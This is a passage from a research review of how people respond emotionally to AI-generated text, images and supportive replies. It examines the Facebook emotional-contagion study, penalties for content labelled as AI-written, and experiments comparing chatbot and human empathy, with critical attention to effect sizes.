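Rewriting could still affect opinions. For the speaker, the p-value of 0.50 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly half a point less support to a quarter of a point more, which rules out a change as large as the one in perceived fairness but not a small one. Each person read one text once, so the results don't show what would happen after months of reading rewritten news.

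### The Facebook feed experiment

The best-known test of longer exposure used posts written by people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Some users then saw fewer positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Control groups saw fewer posts by a similar share, removed at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts that week.

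Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect had a d of 0.02, about a seventeenth of the effect of tone on disgust calculated above. The two figures measure different things, though, since one is based on word counts over a week and the other on ratings made straight after reading.

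The experiment found a very small change in users' word use, but the researchers didn't ask users how they felt. Users may have become slightly gloomier, or they may only have matched the tone around them, since cheerful news can seem tactless in a gloomy feed. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* cites the experiment as evidence of the "powerful influence" of curated content on users' emotional states, which overstates the result.

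The experiment caused a dispute over consent. Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that agreeing to general terms is different from agreeing to take part in a psychological experiment, and that users had no chance to opt out. The journal, PNAS, later published an expression of concern about these issues but did not retract the article.

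Later researchers looked for methods that didn't alter feeds. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users for a week and found that people tended to post positive tweets after seeing more positive content than usual, and negative tweets after seeing more negative content. Observation can't fully separate the influence of the feed from shared causes, such as a football result that pleases both a user and the people they follow.

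#### Why a tiny effect might matter

An effect too small for any one person to notice can still change how many people reach an extreme. If mood follows a bell curve and the 5% of people with the lowest mood are in distress, a drop of 0.02 standard deviations in everyone's mood would raise that share to about 5.2%. That is about 2,000 more people in distress for every million readers.

This argument makes several assumptions, and the Facebook experiment does not establish them:

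- The effect has to be on feelings. If users only changed their choice of words, nobody became more distressed.
- The drop has to reach people who are already close to distress. An average can hide the fact that only cheerful users changed, in which case the number in distress would stay the same.
- The effect has to last, or recur with each exposure. A dip that passes within minutes matters less, and people may get used to a gloomier feed.
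- The cut-off has to mean something. The extra 2,000 people were only just above it before, so each of them feels only slightly worse.

For AI content, the argument also depends on most machine-written text shifting feelings in the same direction. If AI-written posts with a flattened emotional tone slightly calm people and AI-written outrage slightly upsets them, the effects could partly cancel out.

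The total effect could be larger if emotional tone spreads between users. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The study used rain as a natural experiment because a user's posts can't cause the weather. Like the feed experiment, it measured what people wrote rather than how they felt.

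Researchers could run the same kind of test for AI by replacing some human posts in a feed with AI rewrites and asking users about their mood. They would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.02. The FEMA experiment had 45 readers per version, so it could reliably detect a difference between two versions only if d was about 0.6 or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as Facebook's.

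### Emotional AI images on Facebook

On Facebook, AI-made pictures of suffering children or idyllic farms attract large numbers of reactions. In *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi analysed Facebook pages that post such images and 8,922 user reactions. The study categorised the images' features and the most common responses, which it explained through cognitive biases. In *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, a summary of research published in the same journal, Dolan (2026) singles out nostalgic rural scenes and neglected children as themes that prompt engagement and bypass critical thinking.

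This research measured engagement, not feelings. Someone who comments "God bless" under a picture of a hungry child may be close to tears or may be commenting out of habit, while someone deeply upset may scroll on without reacting. Some comments may not come from real people. Facebook's ranking also affects who sees a picture, so high engagement can reflect wide distribution as much as strong emotion.

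The rewritten posts above show that engagement and feeling can diverge. After the chain of rewrites, readers felt less connected to the mild post's author and were less likely to react to the post, but they were more willing to share it. Someone who tracked only shares would have concluded that the rewritten post moved people more.

*Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) reports a suggestion that emotional AI images lead people to respond before considering whether the images are real. This is plausible, but counts of reactions can't test it because they don't show what people felt or thought first. An experiment could test it by showing people the same image with and without a pause before they could react, and asking what they felt and whether they thought the image was real.

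*Emotional disinformation and engagement bait* examined only Albanian-language Facebook posts that combined AI images with captions asking for a response. It attributed their wide spread to anger, fear, pride and empathy. Because it included no similar posts that lacked one or the other, the study can't show whether the image, the emotion or the request for a response made them spread.

These studies also do not show that an AI picture of a neglected child moves people more than a real photograph would. When Behnke and colleagues compared AI pictures with real photographs directly, the average difference in the intended emotion was close to zero. The main advantage for whoever runs such a page may be supply, since they can generate a new picture every hour and keep those that get the most reactions.

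## What changes when people believe a machine made it

When people believe AI made something, they usually rate it slightly lower than identical material labeled as human-made, and they report less enjoyment and absorption. The difference is often too small for a single experiment to detect, and many readers don't notice the label. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but these predict many of the same results.

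### Real faces labelled as fake

*Deepfake smiles matter less* (Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a face has less effect on people who think AI generated it. Thirty people saw 180 smiling, neutral or angry faces, and the word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared about a second before each one. Participants had just watched a video about convincing AI-made faces, so they took "FAKE" to mean that AI had generated the face. Every face actually belonged to a real person, and each picture was labeled "REAL" for some participants and "FAKE" for others.

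Participants rated each expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive), so the ratings measure the emotion they perceived in the faces, not their own feelings. Smiles averaged 75.0 with the "REAL" label and 73.1 with the "FAKE" label. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of neutral or angry faces. The "FAKE" label reliably reduced the gap between smiling and neutral faces, but only from 26.9 points to 25.7, or by about 5%.

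The researchers also recorded four brain waves. The P1 occurs about 100 milliseconds after a face appears and responds to basic features such as contrast. The N170, at about 170 milliseconds, is especially sensitive to faces and their expressions. The early posterior negativity, at 200 to 350 milliseconds, reflects a fast, automatic response to emotional material. The late positive potential, which the researchers averaged between 400 and 600 milliseconds, reflects longer evaluation.

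The table shows the difference, in microvolts, between responses to emotional and neutral faces. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Brain wave | Smiles, "REAL" | Smiles, "FAKE" | Anger, "REAL" | Anger, "FAKE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.51* | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| N170 | 0.49* | 0.16 | 0.59* | 0.37* |
| Early posterior negativity | 0.54* | 0.28 | 0.69* | 0.57* |
| Late positive potential | 0.42 | 0.53* | 0.59* | 0.78* |

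Brain responses to smiles labelled real differed from responses to neutral faces in the three earlier waves, while responses to smiles labelled fake differed only in the last. Eiserbeck and colleagues suggest that a smile labelled fake makes less of an immediate impression, and that the brain then "looks twice" when judging it. Angry faces produced much the same pattern under both labels.

But the contrast is weaker than the significance results make it look. For the P1, a difference of 0.51 was significant and one of 0.40 was not, although the two are close. When the researchers tested directly whether the label changed the effect of smiles, they found no significant change in any of the four waves. They acknowledge that this weakens their conclusions about the brain and that the ratings are firmer evidence.

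The averages also suggest that the brain's response to smiles barely weakened when they were labelled fake. In the early posterior negativity, where a lower value means a stronger response, smiles averaged 0.86 microvolts when labelled real and about 0.88 when labelled fake. Neutral faces averaged 1.40 when labelled real and 1.16 when labelled fake. The gap between smiles and neutral faces therefore narrowed mainly because neutral faces produced a stronger response when people thought they were fake. Similarly, Gilbert and colleagues found that neutral AI pictures produced a larger brain response than neutral photographs.

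Eiserbeck and colleagues argue that the label affected ratings of smiles but not of anger because people react to an angry face, which may signal danger, whatever its source. A smile, they argue, signals friendliness, which means little coming from someone who doesn't exist. The label's wording could also have contributed, since people often talk about fake smiles but rarely about fake frowns. A label such as "AI-generated" would avoid that association.

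### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest series of label experiments, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. Each participant read one piece of creative writing and was told, truly or falsely, that a person or an AI had written it. Believing that an AI wrote the piece lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

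In the first experiment, 1,342 people read poems by ChatGPT. The correlation between the AI label and enjoyment was −0.068, which is a small effect (d of about 0.14).

Raj and his co-authors repeatedly tried to eliminate the penalty, as their *Online Appendix* describes. They first varied the writing, comparing poems with prose, first-person with third-person narrators, and happy subjects with sad ones. They also tried stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. Some changes reduced the penalty once but not again. Alien characters, for example, reduced the enjoyment penalty in one experiment (p = 0.004) but not in the next (p = 0.489).

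The penalty for text that readers believed was written by AI did not change when they judged its coherence instead of its artistry, or when they first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two follow-up experiments did not reproduce this.

Saying that a person had written the piece with AI didn't help either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human authors. Labelling a story as AI-written lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and labelling it as written by a person using AI lowered it by 0.390. This experiment also shows that the penalty isn't limited to mediocre writing by ChatGPT.

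Most of the ratings were judgments of the text, such as its quality and creativity. But in three of the experiments, the label also affected readers' answers to a single question about their emotional response, which is closer to felt emotion. In two other experiments, the AI label did not increase mixed feelings, meaning that readers saw both good and bad in the same piece.

#### The evidence for authenticity

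The researchers favor the explanation that AI writing seems less authentic. The label made writing seem less authentic in every experiment that measured authenticity. When the researchers adjusted for this, the label's effect on ratings usually disappeared, although in one experiment its effect on creativity ratings only shrank. They also tested whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, but this did not explain the lower ratings.

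This is a mediation analysis, like the one for pronouns in ChatGPT's stories, and it has the same weakness. A reader who enjoys a story less may call it less authentic as a result. Adjusting for effort, meaningfulness or the author's understanding of feelings also removed the penalty in some experiments.

The concept of authenticity is also a problem. Someone who believes that ChatGPT wrote a personal story might call it inauthentic simply because no person lived it. The authenticity rating would then partly measure whether the reader believed the label, and wouldn't explain why that belief made the story less enjoyable.

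### Absorption and persuasion

The AI label can also make stories less absorbing and less persuasive. In the three experiments by Chu and Liu, the label lowered transportation (absorption in the story), led readers to argue against the story more in their heads, and reduced their agreement with the beliefs it supported. The lower absorption and weaker persuasion may be connected, because absorbed readers have less attention left for objections.

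Labeling stories as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports that AI stories were as persuasive as human ones, but that comparison is based on who actually wrote them. Both findings can be true because the researchers sometimes swapped the labels. They used one story of about 1,100 words and two health-related stories of about 480 words, so the results may not apply to a novel.

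One reason for the lower absorption may be that readers use what they know about an author to judge a story. Messingschlager and Appel argue that readers expect realism from an author with relevant life experience, which makes it easier for them to become absorbed. An AI has no such experience, even if its story is just as realistic.

### News labelled as AI-written

News readers usually care more about what happened than about the author's own experiences, but an AI label still affects their response. In three experiments with 1,600 people, reported in *When the news comes from a bot* (2025), Zhao, Zhou and Wang labelled factual, partisan and conspiratorial news items as written by a person or by AI. Without a label, readers couldn't reliably tell which items AI had written.

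The AI label lowered readers' affective evaluations, but less so for partisan and conspiratorial items, which were more emotional. Readers also engaged more with those items and were more inclined to share them, even when they thought AI had written them. The evaluations are only indirect evidence of how readers felt.

If the emotional items were about threats, the label may have had less effect on them for the same reason it had less effect on angry faces. But they also differed from the factual items in subject and political appeal, and readers who agreed with a partisan item may not have cared who wrote it.

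The label also lowered readers' cognitive evaluations (what they thought of an item) for both accurate and inaccurate items. Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, an earlier review of 30 experiments, also found that machine authorship slightly reduced credibility.

### When the label does little

Some experiments find no reliable effect, but that doesn't always contradict the others. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale covering enjoyment, creativity, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was significant.

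The gap between the human and AI labels is d ≈ 0.14, the same as the effect on enjoyment in the first of the 16 experiments, but this estimate is less precise. With about 80 people per label, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, so the result is consistent with no penalty or with one several times larger than average. The stories with no label scored lowest, which the researchers had not predicted.

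People may also criticise AI writing without becoming less willing to read it or pay for it. Abel had 654 people read part of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, then asked how much they would pay or work to read the rest. The AI label lowered their assessments of the content but did not affect how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Similarly, Raj and his co-authors offered 864 readers another sample if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and the label made no significant difference to how many accepted.

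Reading time and payment measure feeling less directly than a question about enjoyment does, but they are less affected by participants' guesses about what the researchers expect. Some of the drop in ratings when people believe a machine made something may therefore reflect their opinion of AI rather than a loss of pleasure.

An AI label may have less effect on persuasive text that doesn't tell a story. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages about public policy, including drug imports and pay for college athletes, persuaded readers even when labeled as AI-generated. Readers can weigh an argument about drug imports without imagining anyone's life, so it may matter less to them who wrote it.

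#### A label that most readers missed

A label can also have no effect because readers don't notice it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults read a short text ChatGPT had written about nutrition. For about half of them, a note below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The others got no information about the source.

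Of the 383 people who saw the labelled text, only 41.5% said that it had named a source, and only 135 (35%) could say that the source was AI. They answered these questions after rating the text and drafting a message to a friend about it, so some may have noticed the label and then forgotten it.

The note had no significant effect on any rating. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it (d = 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.28). The rating closest to a measure of feeling was how boring or captivating readers found the text, and it differed even less (d = 0.07).

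Because the researchers assigned the note at random, the experiment is a fair test of adding a small note below a text. It is a poor test of believing that AI wrote the text, since most readers did not take that in. The effect of the belief can be estimated by assuming that the note affected only the 35% who could name AI. Dividing by that share gives

d = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

for trust, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.80. The experiment is therefore compatible with no effect of belief on trust, or with a large one.

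Readers who noticed the note were less willing to share the information than those who missed it (3.34 out of 7, compared with 3.83). But readers weren't randomly assigned to notice it. Those who did were also better educated and knew more about nutrition, so they might have been choosier about sharing it anyway. The study also had no group who thought a person had written the text, so it can't show how AI compares with a human author.

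A more prominent label would help. Todasco and Cesare put the author's name above the story, and only 14% of their participants failed to identify it afterwards, although they chose from a list of answers. In a second experiment on relationship advice, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. But a more noticeable label also makes it easier for participants to guess what the experiment is about. Mitrevska and colleagues also cite research showing that a label's wording, placement and appearance affect what people think it means.

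### Why belief might matter

The four main explanations make different predictions, although they overlap.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| AI work seems less authentic | The label should lower ratings even of excellent work, and of work that a person made with AI |
| AI work seems to take less effort | The penalty should shrink if a person worked hard on the piece, and hasty human work should suffer too |
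| There is no mind behind the words | The penalty should be largest for personal or emotional material, and smaller if people think AI understands feelings |
| People dislike AI in general | The penalty should affect every kind of material and rating, but mainly among people who dislike AI |

#### Effort

People think AI-generated work takes less effort to make. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written, and 6 minutes when the same story was labeled as AI-written. Those who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.29).

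These low estimates of writing time may not have reduced readers' enjoyment. For one of the two stories, the study's statistical model implies that the AI label made the story seem quick to write, which lowered enjoyment by about one point. But readers enjoyed that story about equally whether it was labeled AI (4.88) or human (4.79), so if the model is right, something else about the AI label must have raised enjoyment by about 1.1 points. More likely, some readers enjoyed the story for other reasons and assumed it had taken longer to write because it was good. For the second story, the model's estimate was close to the actual gap in enjoyment, so perceived effort could still explain that gap.

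The prize-winning stories also count against a simple version of this explanation. Writing a story with AI presumably takes a person more effort than leaving it to AI alone, but readers penalised both equally. But they may have assumed that the person did very little. To settle this, researchers would have to tell some readers that the author spent an hour revising an AI draft and others that the author spent a month.

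#### A mind behind the words

The best evidence for the idea that readers miss a human mind comes from personal messages. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of several texts. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited some share of each text, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to rate the writers again. AI had in fact written all the texts.

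Participants rated a text's author, then did so again after being told that AI was used to write it. The larger the supposed share of AI writing, the more the ratings fell. Authors now seemed less caring and likeable, especially if they had written a letter of thanks or encouragement. Competence ratings fell less for these letters than for factual texts such as encyclopedia entries. Some participants said that an apology written with AI couldn't be sincere. Others now called the writing "mechanical", although the text hadn't changed.

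But in the creative-writing series, a first-person narrator or an emotional subject did not consistently increase the penalty. In one experiment, some participants first read an article that had raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities in earlier tests, but this did not reduce the penalty. Perhaps readers expect sincerity from a letter to a particular person, but not from a poem by a stranger.

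The face experiment is also hard to explain this way. A person who doesn't exist feels neither joy nor anger, so both expressions should have had a weaker effect, but only smiles did. The explanation works only with an added assumption, for example that people react to threats before they consider the source.

#### Disliking AI

A general dislike of AI explains some of the penalty. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, while the label made little difference to people with a high opinion of AI. Similarly, Grassini and Koivisto found that people with positive attitudes to technology responded more warmly than average to pictures they believed were AI-made.

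Dislike alone would not explain the uneven results for letters and encyclopedia entries, or why ratings fell for smiles but not for angry faces. It may determine how strongly people react, but they object to different things depending on the type of material.

#### What the experiments can separate

Lower perceived authenticity could explain most of the results, including the penalty for prize-winning stories and for collaboration with AI. This is partly because the idea is so broad that it also covers works that seem to have taken less effort or to have no human mind behind them. The same overlap appears in advertising. *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the AI label lowered people's intention to buy the food, and links this to lower perceived authenticity, less perceived effort and worse expected taste.

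Liking can also shape beliefs about the source. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw art without labels tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, whatever the true source. Assigning labels at random rules this out as the cause of the penalty for AI labels. But readers usually rate a work's authenticity and quality in the same sitting, so low authenticity ratings could be a result of liking the work less instead of an explanation for it.

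The experiments weaken the simplest versions of the effort and general-dislike explanations, but they can't separate the effect of authenticity from the effects of its likely components. Researchers would need to vary those components one at a time. For example, they could give everyone the same story about grief but tell some readers that AI wrote all of it, others that AI put a widow's own account into words, and others that a novelist with no such experience wrote it. If only the first description weakened the story's effect, the missing experience would matter more than the use of AI.

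### Is the effect shrinking?

There is no clear evidence that the penalty has faded. It persisted throughout the creative-writing series, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and it was not consistently smaller among people familiar with AI tools. But chatbots were still new to many people then, and AI and how people use it have changed a lot since.

Newer results are mixed. In the Villanova study of August 2026, readers rated stories about 3% higher if they thought a person had written them, about half the 6.2% penalty in the earlier series. The two studies used different stories and questions, so the difference doesn't establish a trend. The food-image experiments and the July 2026 advertising study show that labels still affect people's responses.

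In the study by Nakano and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less when they found out it had been used, so the penalty might shrink as more people learn about AI. Alternatively, people who already like AI may be more likely to learn about it, in which case teaching everyone else would have less effect.

The best test would be to repeat one experiment every few years with the same texts, labels and questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d from 0.14 to 0.07, researchers would need about 6,400 people per label in each of two years, or 25,600 in total. That is nearly as many people as took part in all 16 creative-writing experiments.

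## Supportive replies to people's own troubles

People who describe a problem and receive one written reply feel more heard if an AI wrote it, but less heard if they believe an AI wrote it. In the main experiment to vary both who wrote the reply and who people believed wrote it, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about as heard by an AI they knew was an AI as by a stranger they knew was a person. When people can choose who replies, most still ask for a person.

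Unlike a story about someone else, a supportive reply is about the reader's own life. The reader therefore knows things that an onlooker doesn't, such as which detail hurts most and whether the reply has missed it. The next study also compares human and AI writers more fairly than the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where ChatGPT had read the participant's account and the human author had not. This time, the person and the AI both replied to the same account.

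### What "feeling heard" measures

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) measured how heard recipients felt by having them rate six statements from 1 to 7. One was "This response makes me feel understood", and the others were about feeling validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The score for feeling heard is the average of the six ratings.

These statements describe how people feel treated, which is closer to felt emotion than a rating of the text is, but isn't the same as mood. A man whose father has just died might feel completely understood by a reply and still be just as sad.

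A reply that scores highly isn't necessarily good for the recipient either. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong warns that validating language can do harm in some contexts, such as when someone is considering self-harm.

### True and false labels

Yin and colleagues recorded 501 people describing a complicated situation they were dealing with. Either another participant or Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, then wrote a reply, and the researchers kept the human and AI replies similar in length. One participant couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy another. Bing Chat didn't recommend either option. It replied that this sounded stressful, that both options had pros and cons, and that it hoped the person would find a solution.

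When the recipients returned to read their replies, the researchers told each of them, truly or falsely, that a person or Bing Chat had written the reply. The figures here are from a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, which includes a reanalysis of the public data from 455 recipients. Their ratings of how heard they felt averaged 5.74 for replies by Bing Chat and 5.17 for human replies (d = 0.41). The ratings averaged 5.81 for replies labelled as human and 5.13 for those labelled as AI (d = 0.49).

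The interaction between who wrote a reply and how it was labeled was almost exactly zero (F = 0.006), so adding the two effects to the overall average of 5.46 gives the average for each combination. AI-written replies scored about 0.29 points above the overall average and human-written replies 0.29 below. The human label added 0.34 points and the AI label subtracted 0.34. AI-written replies labeled as AI therefore averaged about 5.4 (5.46 + 0.29 − 0.34).

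| Feeling heard (1–7) | Stated source: person | Stated source: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual source: person | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Actual source: AI | 6.1 | 5.4 |

With honest labels, the human and AI replies scored almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.4.

The size of the label effect varied by question. Each figure in the next table is the average for the AI label minus the average for the human label.

| Rating (1–7) | Effect of AI writing | Effect of AI label |
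|---|---|---|
| The reply is accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| I feel heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| I feel connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

The label most affected how connected recipients felt, which depends on there being someone to connect with. It had the least effect on whether they thought the reply captured what they had said, which they could check against their own account.

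The AI label also mattered less to people who liked Bing Chat. Among people with a neutral opinion of it, the label lowered how heard they felt by about 0.90 points. This drop shrank by 0.41 points for each extra point of liking on a scale from −3 to 3, so it was about 0.08 points for someone at +2.

The data also include ratings of emotions such as hope, distress and unease, but the study's main conclusions are about feeling heard. They don't establish that the AI's replies left people less distressed.

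### Why the AI replies did better

Bing Chat was somewhat better than the human responders at working out what people felt. The recipients had rated six emotions in their situation from 1 to 7, and both Bing Chat and the human responders estimated those ratings. For sadness, Bing Chat was off by 1.25 points on average and the human responders by 1.58. Bing Chat was also closer on fear, disgust and happiness, but both were off by an average of 1.61 points on anger.

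In a follow-up, onlookers who rated the same replies thought the AI ones gave more emotional support (5.76 against 4.64, d = 1.01) and fewer practical suggestions (3.28 against 4.31, d = 0.67). Yin and colleagues suggest that too much practical advice may make people feel less heard. Their data provide little evidence for this, because the correlation between how practical onlookers found a reply and how heard its recipient felt was only −0.02.

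Another possible explanation is that the AI wrote fewer bad replies. Its emotional support scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 1.38 for human replies. Among replies one standard deviation above their group's average, AI replies scored about 6.5 and human replies about 6.0, a gap of 0.5 points. One standard deviation below average, the scores were about 5.0 and 3.3, a gap of 1.7 points.

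This fits an argument by the psychologist Mark Thornton, described by the Association for Psychological Science, that AI empathy is like the averaged guesses of a crowd. A language model learns from a vast number of people comforting each other, and combining what they say removes the blunders that any one person might make. If so, the AI's advantage should be smaller when the human replies are carefully chosen, and a later study that used such replies found that it was.

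### Nine studies that changed only the label

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the label in more depth in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply and only the stated source varied, so any difference between the groups must come from who participants believed had written it.

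Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, when they thought a person had written them. An earlier version of the research, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, lists positive emotions, negative emotions and feelings of support separately from perceived empathy, so the label changed how people felt as well as how they judged the reply.

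In the first study, the human label raised perceived empathy by d = 0.34 and a score called positivity resonance by d = 0.43. That score covers shared warmth, feeling energised and uplifted, and mutual trust, so it measures both pleasant feeling and how people judged the relationship. It doesn't replace separate ratings of positive and negative emotion, but the result suggests that the label's effect wasn't limited to one question about empathy.

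The effect persisted across different language models, reply lengths and delays. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. An AI label lowered ratings less for replies that mostly showed understanding, much as it lowered accuracy ratings less in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

#### An independent replication

Dora Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025) repeated the first study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some participants thought they were paired with an AI, and others with another person. They described a recent experience and waited 60 seconds for the reply. Zhao excluded people who failed an attention check or had no usable exchange, which left 272 of the 348.

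Perceived empathy averaged 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label (d = 0.47). Positivity resonance averaged 77.6 out of 100 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label (d = 0.37). So most people thought the reply was very empathic even when it was labeled as AI.

A few people seem to have disliked the AI label intensely. Like the original study, Zhao dropped extreme scores. Judging by the averages, this removed nine people from the AI-label group and four from the human-label group. With them included, the averages appear to be 8.94 and 8.03, which widens the gap from 0.70 to 0.91 points.

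#### Suspecting hidden AI help

Some participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues suspected, without any prompting, that their human partner had used AI. The more they suspected it, the less empathy and support they saw in the reply.

Zhao's figures weakly support this result, although Zhao reports that it did not replicate. Zhao tested whether suspicion of outside help had a different effect under the human label than under the AI label, and found no significant difference (p = 0.28). That test is indirect, and the effect under the human label alone is more relevant. Zhao's figures imply that perceived empathy under the human label fell by 0.31 points for each standard deviation of suspicion, with a standard error of about 0.15. This drop is just large enough to be statistically significant.

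Cause and effect are hard to separate here, as with the pictures that viewers suspected were AI-made. An experiment with assigned labels gives firmer evidence. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that readers rated advice as less empathic if they thought AI had written it (d = 0.27), and by almost the same amount if they thought a person had written it with AI (d = 0.26).

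#### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a person over an AI. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately.

This shows that people value a human reply, but not that they would feel better after getting it. Someone who waits two weeks for a reply about a quarrel may have made up by then. The wait itself also feels bad, which a rating taken after the reply wouldn't measure.

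### Relationship advice and the missing penalty

Festor and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They conclude that the wording of relationship advice matters more than beliefs about who wrote it, and that there is limited evidence that people rate advice lower when it is labeled as AI-generated. In their first experiment, GPT-4, which led in overall quality, was also rated higher for detecting the person's emotions (d = 0.50) and wanting to engage with them empathetically (d = 0.34), but not for seeming to share similar emotions or situations. The label had no significant effect on these ratings either.

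The results of the second experiment, which had 500 participants and more prominent labels, agree with the other research more than the conclusion suggests. The AI label lowered the average rating for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 (d = 0.26) and the rating for sharing emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. It also lowered the other two ratings, but their p-values of 0.04 and 0.012 missed the threshold of 0.01 that Festor and colleagues had set. By the usual threshold of 0.05, all four effects were significant.

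The advantage of GPT-4's writing held up in this experiment, although one published effect size is wrong. The article gives d = 0.68 for wanting to engage empathetically, with the same confidence interval as for detecting emotions. The averages were 4.28 for GPT-4 and 3.93 for people, with standard deviations of 0.80 and 1.02, so

d = (4.28 − 3.93) / √((0.80² + 1.02²) / 2) = 0.35 / 0.92 ≈ 0.38.

The remaining disagreement is about the size of the label effect. The table compares the estimates.

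| Experiment | Whose problem? | Rating | Label effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Rater's own | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Zhao's replication | Rater's own | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Rater's own | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Reis and colleagues | Someone else's | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Someone else's | Overall quality | 0.26 |
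| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Someone else's | Overall quality | About 0.16 |

#### Recipients and onlookers

The label had a larger effect in all three experiments where people rated replies to their own problems. This makes sense if people in distress want someone to care about them, while onlookers only judge whether the advice is good.

Recipients and onlookers don't seem to differ much in how they judge the writing itself. In the study by Yin and colleagues, recipients rated the AI replies 0.57 points higher for making them feel heard, and onlookers thought the same replies would score 0.51 points higher. If being the recipient makes a difference, it probably affects how people react to the label saying who wrote the reply.

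But the experiments also asked different questions, which alone could explain the pattern. Among recipients in the study by Yin and colleagues, the label effect ranged from d = 0.22 for accuracy to 0.56 for connection, a wider range than the one in the table. Festor and colleagues asked mainly about the advice and its author, with a single question for each quality. Answers to single questions are noisier than averages of several, which makes effects look smaller.

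#### Other differences

The strength of the label probably matters too. In the first advice experiment, 31% of participants failed to recall the stated source, compared with 17% in the second, where the label had a larger effect on overall quality. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues had an even stronger reason to believe the label, because they waited while another person was supposedly writing to them.

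The choice of texts may also have weakened the AI label. From a set of texts written to sound human, Festor and colleagues used the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had rated most human. The AI texts averaged 4.40 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely human-written". A reader who sees "generated by AI" above such a text may doubt the label or forget it.

Festor and colleagues also suggest that people have become used to AI, which would make the penalty fade. Zhao's December 2025 replication counts against this, because its label effect was slightly larger than the original.

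Together, the differences in questions, labels and texts could account for most of the conflict. The 99% confidence interval for overall quality in the second advice experiment runs from 0.13 to 0.42, which includes the 0.34 from the first study by Rubin and colleagues. To isolate the effect of the rater's role, researchers would have to show each reply to both its recipient and an onlooker, with the same label and questions.

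### Trained crisis responders

Most of the human replies described so far came from untrained volunteers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compared GPT-4 with more skilled human responders in four experiments with 556 onlookers. In the first two, the human replies came from the five writers a panel ranked most compassionate out of ten. In the last two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

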